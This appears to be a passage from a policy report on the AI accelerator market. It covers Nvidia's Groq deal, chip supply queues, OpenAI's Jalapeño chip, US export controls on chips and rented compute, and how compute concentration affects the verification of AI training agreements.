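Nvidia introduced that chip in March 2026. It works alongside Rubin GPUs, which handle the attention step while the Groq chips do other parts of the calculation. According to Nvidia (2026), the chip was in full production by late August, with the neocloud Nebius as its first cloud customer. Groq's technology may therefore have reached other clouds faster than Groq could have managed alone. But developers lost an independent supplier whose competition put some pressure on Nvidia's prices.

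US officials have questioned whether Nvidia's deal with Groq was effectively a takeover. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic senators, wrote to Nvidia in March that it appeared to have structured the deal to avoid antitrust review. In January, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission announced an inquiry into large technology companies that hire a start-up's leaders instead of buying the company. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged the commission and the Justice Department not to let such deals escape the usual reviews. Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported in September that the Justice Department had opened its own investigation soon after the Groq announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information.

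Nvidia replied that the Groq story showed the American system promoting innovation, rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. The investors' gains and the quick launch of the new chip support this claim, but they don't address the senators' complaint that the companies avoided a review. The non-exclusive licence is a better defence in principle, but a competitor that licensed Groq's designs would not get the people who know them best.

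Nvidia's Groq deal may also change what start-ups aim for, because an investor who can sell to Nvidia at three times a start-up's last valuation has less reason to fund years of trying to get its chips listed by a cloud provider. Goldman (2026) reports in *After Nvidia's Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups* that analysts saw other inference-chip companies, including Cerebras, as newly attractive takeover targets. Cerebras sold shares to the public instead of being acquired.

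Nvidia is also expanding in software. In September it announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to Kyal (2026), in *Nvidia postQ*. Nvidia could then favour its own chips in the site's sample code and default settings. That would be risky, because the site's value depends on people with every kind of chip using it.

### The queue for factories and memory

Nvidia itself depends on TSMC and the memory makers, and has been reserving their output far in advance. The earliest figure below is from Fortune (2026), and the April and July figures are from Jon Peddie Research.

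| End of quarter | Nvidia's supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

Nvidia's supply commitments grew in a year from less than three months' revenue to more than nine months' revenue. Kress said the jump between April and July was mainly for memory and that Nvidia had secured critical components for the next several years. Nvidia spent about $29 billion on making and delivering its products in the latest quarter, so the $390 billion of commitments would last more than three years at that rate. It will probably use the supplies sooner, because its sales are growing quickly.

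TSMC does not publish how it divides its production lines and packaging capacity among customers, so outsiders can't tell how often it turns a small designer away. But suppliers have good reasons to prefer the largest buyers. A memory maker that builds a new production line needs years of orders to pay for it. Nvidia can promise those orders, while a start-up with one product can't and might go bankrupt before it pays.

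A small chip designer can lose a sale even after a cloud has tested its chip and wants it. Suppose a cloud orders 50,000 chips that cost $7,500 each to make. The designer has to commit $375 million to its suppliers before the cloud pays for most of the chips. That is more than half of what Graphcore raised from investors. If the designer can get memory for only 10,000 chips, the cloud's fixed engineering cost per chip would be five times as high.

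Waiting also hurts a start-up because Nvidia's products keep improving. If the start-up's chip does a unit of work for 30% less than Nvidia's current GPU, and Nvidia's next GPU does 40% more work per dollar than the current one, the start-up's advantage almost disappears. A year in the queue might therefore be enough to make a cloud provider lose interest.

Chip designers can partly get around supply limits. A cloud that badly wants a chip can pay in advance or reserve the parts itself. Cerebras keeps its memory on the wafer, so it avoids the wait for high-bandwidth memory, but each processor it sells uses a whole wafer from the foundry. Very large companies also have to wait for manufacturing capacity. Amazon's chip chief named production at TSMC as the main obstacle to selling more Trainium, and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that OpenAI's chip uses the same 3-nanometre generation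 of TSMC technology as Trainium3.

### OpenAI's suppliers and its own chip

OpenAI has done the most to spread its orders among chip suppliers. It has agreements with most of Nvidia's competitors, although Huang wrote in August that OpenAI had also committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030, according to Parekh.

| Chip | What OpenAI has agreed or planned |
|---|---|
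| Nvidia GPUs | About $600 billion of servers through 2030 |
| AMD GPUs | A multi-year supply agreement |
| Amazon's Trainium | About two gigawatts, starting in 2027 |
| Cerebras's wafer-scale chips | 750 megawatts through 2028, worth more than $20 billion |
| Google's TPU | A reported plan to buy, on undisclosed terms |
| Jalapeño, its own chip | First deployment planned for the end of 2026 |

Jalapeño is OpenAI's inference chip. OpenAI did the core design, Broadcom turned it into a chip that a foundry could make and supplied the networking, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI wanted more capacity, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months from the first hiring to the finished design, while OpenAI counts nine months from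 the initial design.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports tests of three open-weight models on SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. At peak output, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, and finished requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. SemiAnalysis says first-generation chips are usually uncompetitive, but it found that on several leading open models Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip SemiAnalysis had been able to test.

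The lead shrinks or reverses when measured per chip. Jalapeño has a power rating of 700 watts, compared with 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying OpenAI's per-watt results by these ratings shows that each Jalapeño did about 11% more work than a GB200 on one model, but 17% to 23% less than a GB300 on the other two. Work per watt is a sensible measure for a company short of electricity, but a cloud choosing a chip also needs to know its price. The comparison also left out Vera Rubin, which Nvidia has since started shipping.

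OpenAI had less trouble with software than most newcomers. Within two months, its engineers used its own coding models to get three open-weight models outside the original plan running well on its Jalapeño chip. For some parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than human experts' code. This is stronger evidence that AI tools can reduce the work of porting than any available for TPUs, though OpenAI's engineers had designed the chip to be easy for AI to program and had unlimited access to it.

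Clouds will host Jalapeño because OpenAI wants to use it. Broadcom's chief executive named Microsoft as a partner in the first data centres, even though Microsoft has its own Maia chip. Oracle also intends to deploy Jalapeño, according to a CNBC report relayed by Deutscher. Graphcore had to ask a cloud to take a chip that was still little used, whereas OpenAI can fill the Jalapeño machines itself.

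### What a large buyer can bargain for

OpenAI can use its other suppliers as leverage against Nvidia. A 1% price cut on $600 billion of servers would save it $6 billion, enough for several chip designs at $1 billion each. Jalapeño could therefore be worth the money even if OpenAI made few of them, as long as Nvidia believed it could make more. By Parekh's account, Nvidia quickly offered a new deal when OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025. That is consistent with OpenAI using TPUs to bargain, although it may have had other reasons for backing away from them afterwards.

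Nvidia's gross margin shows little sign that customers are forcing its prices down. It is 1.4 percentage points higher than a year ago. Nvidia expects it to fall next quarter, but expensive memory could cause that as easily as discounts. While chips are scarce, a buyer who threatens to leave has little leverage, because Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else. Large customers seem to be getting concessions in other forms, such as investment, early delivery and guarantees like the one in Ohio. These tie them more closely to Nvidia, so OpenAI has more alternatives than before but also more reasons to stay.

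Anthropic is in a similar position, with its TPU commitments and its orders from Amazon and AMD. Few other developers could copy either company. A developer that spends $2 million a year on Nvidia chips would account for about $1 in every $215,000 of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its current annual rate. The developer probably rents the chips from a cloud provider, so Nvidia may never deal with it directly. It could threaten to move to another cloud, but a threat to change chips is credible only after it has paid to port its software.

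Small developers can still gain when large ones diversify their chip suppliers, because some of the software work reaches open-source tools and the orders keep more chip designers in business. Cheaper inference could also lower the price of calling a model, though OpenAI and Anthropic decide how much of the saving to pass on. But large orders can hurt smaller customers, who need the same factory capacity and electricity.

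### Who can stop a new accelerator

To block a chip, a company has to control something the designer can't get elsewhere. TSMC comes closest, since few designers of advanced accelerators have a practical alternative. A single hyperscaler can block a chip only for its own customers. If every hyperscaler declined it, the designer could still sell to a large buyer, as Cerebras did, but most small developers would probably never use the chip. Cloud providers therefore have the most control over who can rent a chip, and much less over whether it gets made or finds its first big customer.

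| Actor | Strongest effect on a new accelerator | How | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and the memory makers | Could block; more often delay | Fill earlier and larger orders first | A rich customer can pay in advance; some designs need no high-bandwidth memory |
| One hyperscaler | Blocks in its own cloud; discourages elsewhere | Leaves the chip unlisted, or sends work to its own | Other clouds and direct sales |
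| All the hyperscalers together | Block access for most small developers | None lists the chip | Neoclouds, or a cloud run by the designer |
| Nvidia | Blocks at sites with exclusive terms; discourages elsewhere | Credit, early deliveries, and deals for rivals' technology and staff | The largest buyers want alternatives; antitrust inquiries |
| The largest AI developers | Discourage | Withhold the order that would justify production | State-backed buyers, or another large developer |
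| A small developer | Almost none | Keeps using familiar chips | Matters only when many do the same |

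## What the clouds' choices mean for export controls

US export controls apply mainly when a chip crosses a border, so their effect depends on where a chip is and who holds it. A cloud provider decides both when it keeps a chip in the US, puts it in a foreign data centre or sells it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences within the Commerce Department, has rewritten its chip rules several times since 2022. In November 2026 it tried for the first time to control chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

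### How the rules measure a chip

The rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation is the step each cell in a TPU's grid performs. Chipmakers count it as two operations, which is why the formula starts with 2. In practice, TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the length of the numbers in bits. Graphcore's second-generation IPU does 280 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 560 trillion 8-bit ones, so its TPP is 4,480 either way.

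The rules count only the speed a chip reaches without skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's highest published figures for the H100 assume it skips them. Without that shortcut, the H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832.

The other measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The original 2022 export control test was based on how fast chips could exchange data, and Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing that link. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test with simpler limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The density limit stops designers from avoiding the controls with small, modern chips that a buyer could combine. A chip is in the more tightly controlled category if its TPP is at least 4,800,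 or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower category covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92.

The table applies these limits to the makers' published specifications.

| Chip | Trillions of operations a second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
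| Google TPU, fourth generation | 275 (16-bit) | 4,400 | under 600 | over 7.3 | Higher |
| Google TPU, seventh generation (Ironwood) | 4,614 (8-bit) | about 36,900 | not published | – | Higher |
| Amazon Trainium3 | about 2,514 (8-bit) | about 20,100 | not published | – | Higher |
| Graphcore GC200 (second-generation IPU) | 280 (16-bit) | 4,480 | 823 | 5.4 | Lower |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | up to 125,000 (16-bit) | up to 2,000,000 | 46,225 | up to 43 | Higher |

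The fourth-generation TPU has a TPP below 4,800, and only its density puts it in the higher category. The GC200 is just under both of the higher limits. Cerebras's advertised speed relies on skipping zeros, so the wafer's official TPP must be much lower than that speed implies. But even at a hundredth of the advertised speed, its TPP would be 20,000.

TPP has the same weakness as the H100-equivalent, since it measures peak arithmetic and ignores memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, just below the lower category, but its fast memory made it good at running language models. The US government began requiring licences for it in April 2025, and newer rules for China limit memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

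### What needs a licence in December 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and limited how many most countries could receive. A large cloud company that BIS approved as a "universal validated end user" could build data centres in many countries without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the US and close allies, and no more than 7% in any other single country. US companies also had to keep at least half in the US.

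Seven percent of the AI computing power Google owned at the end of 2025 would have been about 350,000 H100-equivalents. Buyers without approved status in a typical middle-tier country would have shared a national allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule would therefore have made a few US clouds the main route for advanced chips to much of the world.

The government never enforced the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, that it would drop the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). BIS formally withdrew it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's summary lists no changes to the TPP and density limits.

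| Where the chips are going | Rule for the higher category |
|---|---|
| Close allies, such as Germany or Japan | Usually no licence |
| Other listed countries, including the United Arab Emirates | Licence; the 2023 rule set a presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence since November 2026, except for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements |
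| China or Macau, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 | Licence, decided case by case |
| China or Macau above that level, and other countries under a US arms embargo at any level | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| A company with a Chinese parent, in any country | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| A data centre anywhere that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Licence since November 2026, decided case by case |

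For brevity, "Chinese" here also describes companies from Macau and from every country under a US arms embargo, more than 20 in all.

The case-by-case policy for China began when President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then set the limits at a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. An exporter must show that US customers have enough of the chip and that the sale will not take factory capacity away from them. Shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to US customers. The buyer must also screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

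An independent laboratory in the US must test samples of each batch before export. Shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the US first. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a 25% import duty, announced in the same week, on chips with similar specifications. Chips for US data centres can avoid the duty, but chips only passing through apparently cannot, which seems to be how the government collects its fee.

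Congress may soon tighten this policy. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in*, reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. A Blackwell GPU's TPP is about 40,000, so BIS already presumes that it will refuse such sales. The Act would mainly stop the administration from relaxing that policy, as it did for the H200. The other two are the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, on checking where chips are. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that China objected when the plan emerged in July,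 calling the measures a threat to global supply chains.

### Keeping a chip, placing it abroad or selling it

If Google installs an Ironwood TPU in one of its US data centres, BIS has no export to license, because TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and Google imports it into the US. A foreign government or company cannot buy the chip and can use it only by renting it from Google.

If Google ships the same TPU to its own data centre abroad, it exports the chip even though the owner has not changed. It would usually not need a licence to ship to Germany, but it would need one for the United Arab Emirates. It could ship to Singapore under the new exception for US companies and send BIS reports instead. A Singaporean cloud company that wanted the same TPU for a building next door would need a licence. The exception therefore gives US hyperscalers an advantage over local providers in five countries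 that BIS considers unusually risky.

If Google sells the TPU to a buyer in the US, such as Oracle, the sale is not an export. If Oracle later moves the TPU to a foreign site, Oracle must get any licence required. If the buyer is abroad, Google is the exporter and must check who owns the buyer and what it plans to do with the chip. Under the November rule, anyone who holds the chip after the sale must get a licence before using it to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, even if they had no part in the original export.

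Sales of TPUs and Trainium chips therefore give BIS more companies to watch. When Google kept every TPU, BIS could ask one company where they all were. Anthropic's leased TPUs already involve lenders, a data-centre operator and Anthropic itself. The publicly known buyers so far are large US companies, which BIS can easily reach. Amazon has mentioned demand outside the US for locally controlled computing, so its plans may be harder to police.

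CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes reports that the company Megaspeed made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China. TPUs and Trainium chips are probably less attractive to smugglers, since they work best in complete systems with their own networks and far fewer programmers know how to use them. But this protection weakens as tools such as TorchTPU make the chips easier to program.

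Trainium3's performance is low enough under the China rules for Amazon to request the same case-by-case review that Nvidia gets for the H200. Its TPP of about 20,100 is below the limit of 21,000, and its published memory bandwidth of 4,900 gigabytes a second is also within the limit. Ironwood is too fast to qualify. But Trainium3 may still be ineligible, because the policy applies only to chips that were commercially available in the US in January 2026, when Amazon was renting Trainium out and not selling it. The policy also caps exports at a share of the chips the company has shipped to US customers, and that number may be zero for a chip that Amazon keeps for itself.

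### Renting a chip without exporting it

For most of this period a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, BIS gave an opinion in January 2009 that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and repeated it in 2014. A customer who rents a machine sends in data and gets results back but receives no hardware or controlled software, so BIS considered that nothing controlled had left the country.

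Leaving rented computing out of export controls made sense when it mostly meant ordinary processors, but it became a large gap once a few clouds owned most of the advanced chips. A Chinese developer could train a model on thousands of Nvidia GPUs in Malaysia and bring the finished model home. Nobody has published a reliable total for this kind of use, and Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese companies' computing power leaves it out.

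In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote use. The bill is not among the three attached to the defence package. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted first, with a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

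The rule controls the chips that go into a data centre but not the rental service itself. Under Morrison Foerster's reading, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, exporters calculate this total by adding up the TPP of every chip.

| Chip | Number that reaches 12 million TPP |
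|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 760 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | about 600 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | about 325 |

A cluster of 760 H100s would draw about 1.1 megawatts, based on CoreWeave's figure for power per chip. Anthropic was using about 1,600 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. The threshold therefore allows small projects but would prevent a Chinese company from renting enough chips in one place to compete at the frontier.

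It applies to each data centre, or to a group of "linked" ones that share work as a single system. A Chinese company could in principle rent 700 H100s at each of twenty separate sites, for 14,000 in all. Training one large model across those sites would be difficult, because the chips would need to exchange results constantly. Answering users' requests would be much easier, since each site could run its own copy of the model.

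The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop. BIS considers them less dangerous. The same GPUs can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day, so the exemption depends on the data centre's operator knowing what its customers are doing, or on customers telling the truth.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence by about 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS will accept comments until 19 January and could still change the rule. Morrison Foerster says the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal are contestable.

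The rule may still leave a gap for chips inside the US. Its summary refers to overseas data centres, while its detailed description covers data centres "wherever located". But a licence is needed only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, and renting out a chip that is already in Virginia involves none of these. A Chinese company that rents one there therefore appears to be outside the rule, unless another restriction, such as a sanctions list, applies to that company. The note from Wiley likewise concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on remote use but not entirely overturned it.

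### Cerebras and the United Arab Emirates

Cerebras had to deal with two separate parts of the US government over its business in Abu Dhabi. When G42 agreed to buy shares in Cerebras, the deal went to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can block foreign investments for security reasons. US officials had worried about G42's earlier ties to China, which G42 said it had cut. The two companies changed the terms to make G42's shares non-voting, and the committee cleared the investment in March 2025. The review had already delayed Cerebras's first attempt to go public.

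The committee looked only at the ownership of Cerebras. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled exports of the company's machines, and its October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement from China to a long list of other countries, including the United Arab Emirates. BIS said it would normally approve licences for these countries unless the buyer had a Chinese parent. Cerebras could therefore expect approval, but it had to wait, and BIS could attach conditions. For example, when the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s in November 2025, it set strict security and reporting requirements.

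G42 could use its first Cerebras supercomputer from Abu Dhabi without an export licence because the machine was in California and the bureau's position on remote access allowed it. The November 2026 rule would not change that, since G42 has no Chinese parent. But G42 would need a licence if it used US chips in its own data centres to supply Chinese companies above the threshold.

The case also shows how much a licence can matter to a small chip designer. The two Abu Dhabi buyers provided most of Cerebras's revenue in 2025. If BIS had refused the exports that some of those sales required, Cerebras would have had to persuade the buyers to leave their machines in the US or find other customers quickly. Losing the same sales would barely affect Nvidia's business. Export rules therefore favour large companies to some extent, even when BIS applies them equally.

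### How Graphcore lost its Chinese business

Graphcore was a British company and TSMC made its chips in Taiwan, but Graphcore still had to follow US export rules. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims control over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and TSMC relies on American tools. The November 2026 rule keeps that worldwide reach.

China had looked promising for Graphcore. Kingsoft Cloud, a Chinese provider, had offered Graphcore's chips to developers, as Azure had. After the October 2023 rule, Graphcore said it would stop selling in China and lay off most of its staff there.

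The table above suggests that the rule affected Graphcore's two chips differently. The GC200 is in the lower category, for which the 2023 rule created an exception that lets an exporter notify BIS and then ship if the agency does not object. The newer Bow has a TPP of about 5,600 at Graphcore's published speed, which puts it in the higher category. Graphcore might have been able to keep selling its older chip, but it could not offer Chinese customers its best one or promise them a future supply of either.

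Even if China had supplied a quarter of Graphcore's 2023 revenue, losing that business would have cost the company only about $1 million a year. The greater harm was probably to its prospects. Chinese clouds were short of Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives, so Graphcore might have found an anchor customer among them.

### Chinese clouds and Huawei's Ascend

Huawei was better placed to take that demand. Its Ascend accelerators date from 2019, but China's large internet companies, such as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, mostly preferred Nvidia, whose software they already used. The US rules made Nvidia's supply unreliable. Reuters reported in November 2023 that Baidu had ordered 1,600 Ascend 910B chips that August for about $62 million, roughly 23 times Graphcore's 2022 revenue.

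Baidu placed the order before the US tightened its limits that October, so it was probably preparing for new restrictions. A cloud that expects to lose its main supplier has a reason to pay for porting early, even if the new chip is worse. Once engineers have made popular models work on Ascend, the next buyer has less porting work to do. The field study of Huawei's accelerators found that such ports can work but are expensive.

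Beijing also put pressure on Nvidia's sales in China. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about the security of the H20, and in September they told leading technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that after the US moved to allow the H200, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said China was rejecting it. Because a few companies buy most of China's AI chips, officials could redirect much of the country's demand by speaking to perhaps half a dozen buyers.

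The two governments' effects are hard to separate. China was promoting domestic chips long before 2022 and would probably have steered some orders to Huawei anyway. But Chinese clouds kept buying Nvidia's weaker export chips when they could, which suggests that they would have bought far fewer Ascends if free to choose. The US restrictions explain why private companies were willing to switch to domestic chips, and Beijing's guidance helps explain why they did not switch back when Washington relaxed its rules.

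Huawei also had a supply problem. Reuters reported in September 2024 that ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910B chips that year and had received fewer than 30,000 by July. Huawei could not make enough, partly because other US rules keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China and stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. The November 2026 rule restricts supply further. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are for AI data centres and need a licence, and designers from China and other restricted countries now have fewer ways to show otherwise.

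The controls on remote access could further increase demand for Huawei's Ascend chips. A Chinese company that loses its rented GPUs in Malaysia has to use fewer chips, rent in smaller amounts or buy at home. If Huawei cannot make enough chips, the controls will mostly reduce Chinese developers' computing power, which benefits the US. If it can, they will also bring Huawei more customers and more engineers who write software for its chips, so the US will gain a short-term advantage but face a stronger competitor.

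### Whether a few large clouds make controls easier to enforce

Concentration has clear advantages for BIS. The hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power, and all five have headquarters in the US, where the government can fine them or prosecute their staff. They will also need more licences and government contracts, so they have more to lose from a violation than a small reseller does. BIS expected its January 2026 policy to bring only about 100 extra licence applications a year, few enough for officials to read closely.

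The known cases of suspected smuggling also tend to involve intermediaries such as Megaspeed. This is weaker evidence for trusting the hyperscalers than it seems, because until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent a large cloud's chips abroad, so there was little reason to cheat and nothing for investigators to find. The new rule will be a better test of whether the hyperscalers can be trusted.

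That test is hard to apply at the scale of the big clouds. The threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, equals about 0.015% of Google's computing power at the end of 2025. That many chips would be hard to miss in a small data centre, but a cloud with hundreds of thousands of customers might not notice a Chinese company renting them through a subsidiary or shell company elsewhere. The big clouds have better systems for checking customers, but each mistake could also give a customer access to much more computing power.

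The bigger danger is a mistake in the rules themselves, because it would affect all the large clouds at once. The 2009 opinion let them all rent out chips they could not have shipped. The new exception for US companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries may have a similar weakness, since it relies on reports from the same few firms.

On balance, the concentration of AI chips in a few large clouds probably makes export controls easier to enforce, as long as the law covers renting chips as well as shipping them. One rule change can close a gap in the controls at all the large clouds together, which would be impossible if thousands of small companies owned the chips. Sales of TPUs and Trainium will gradually reduce this advantage, mostly outside the US.

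The same companies are also well placed to oppose rules they dislike. The diffusion rule would have favored the largest US clouds but capped how much they could build abroad. Industry protests helped end it before it took effect.

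## What concentration does for verification

Enforcing export controls mostly requires knowing where chips go. Enforcing a rule about AI itself, such as a limit on the size of training runs, also requires knowing what the chips are doing. Checking that a company or country follows such a rule is called verification. No treaty limits AI training yet, but researchers have worked out how inspectors could check compliance with one. Their schemes are more practical when a few companies hold most of the chips.

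### What a verifier has to find out

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. A verifier has to check that a company's declared uses of its chips are real and within the rules, and that the company has no undeclared uses, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one. In practice, this means finding out how many chips exist, where they are, who uses them and for what kind of work.

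Large clouds already record much of this. The table is based mainly on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on cloud companies' privacy policies and interviews with six of the companies.

| Question | What a large cloud already records | What its records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist? | Its own inventory, and the power its machines draw | Other companies' chips |
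| Where are they? | The site and server of every chip it runs | Where a chip goes after the cloud sells it |
| Who uses them? | Names, payment details, network addresses and hours rented | Who is behind a shell company |
| For what kind of work? | Number of chips, hours, power use and traffic between machines | The customer's code, data and model |

Even customers who give a false name can hardly falsify the bill, and a cloud provider can use it to calculate the most computation they could have done. An H100 does about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so a customer who rents 10,000 of them for 30 days can do at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations. From 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The provider could tell from the bill alone that this rental was too small for such a run.

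The calculation fails if the customer also rents from other companies, because each provider has records only of its own rentals. But a regulator could compare most of the relevant bills by asking the four hyperscalers with cloud businesses, which together own about 60% of the world's AI computing power.

### Telling training from other work

A customer who rents 100,000 H100s for a month could use them to train a model past the 10^26 threshold or to answer users' questions. To tell these uses apart, Heim and colleagues propose that the cloud provider first list the machines it offers that are large enough to train a leading model, then build a classifier from measurements of known jobs on those machines. Customers who rent such machines would have to prove their identity and say what the machines are for. The provider would compare the stated use with the classifier's result and investigate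 any mismatch.

Heim and colleagues thought this was probably feasible for large training and inference jobs, using data that clouds mostly collect already. They thought a cloud would need to see a customer's code to check finer details, such as which data the customer trained on.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested such a classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine basic readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine types of Nvidia GPU over about 1,400 runs. The classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and retraining the classifier on the disguises. The classifier caught only 43% to 87% of training hidden by new disguises from someone who had studied an earlier version of it.

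When hidden training is rare, even a small error rate can make most alerts false. The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. If a cloud ran 10,000 large jobs and 20 were undeclared training runs, the classifier would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 300 other jobs, so only one alert in 16 would be right. An alert would be a reasonable basis for asking a customer questions, but not for accusing one. The tests used at most eight GPUs at a time, while a leading model trains on tens of thousands. Larger jobs may be easier to spot, since the classifier did best on groups of GPUs.

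### Shavit's scheme for training runs

A classifier can show that someone is training a model, but not whether the training follows the rules. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check compliance.

Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would save a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments, perhaps once every ten days. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and collect the fingerprints. They could then re-run parts of the training, using methods that keep the data confidential, to check that the transcript leads to those fingerprints. Governments would track every chip from the factory so that a developer could not train on a secret stock.

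The number of inspections depends on the share of chips that a forbidden run would use. If that share is q, the chance that n random inspections all miss the run is:

chance of missing = (1 − q)^n

A run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations would use about 4,000 H100s for a year. If the developer has 100,000 chips, the share used in the run, q, is 4%, and inspecting 57 chips leaves a 10% chance of missing the run. Shavit's fuller formula, which accounts for chips that happen to have saved no fingerprint, gives 60 inspections.

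A stock of 20 million chips, roughly the number of H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, would require about 12,000 inspections a year. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so 12 inspectors would be enough. A limit around 10^25 operations would require about 155 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

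Concentrated ownership does not reduce the number of inspections much. Inspectors need to do about 600 whether one company owns a million chips or ten companies own 100,000 each. But concentration would leave them with fewer sites to visit and fewer companies to negotiate with over access.

Shavit's scheme is weakest on chips already in use. It needs firmware that owners cannot secretly replace, but in 2023 many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. Many millions more have since entered service without the logging it requires. The scheme also assumes that the most capable models will continue to need very large training runs on specialised chips.

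### Several layers of checks

Baker and colleagues, whose study is the most detailed of the later ones, describe six methods and would not rely on any single one, though each could in principle check an agreement by itself.

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential checks | Verifiers must trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
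| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Verifiers need their own trusted computers to re-run samples |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
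| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people can lie without getting caught |
| Intelligence agencies | Countries spy on each other | Other countries may not be able to confirm the findings |

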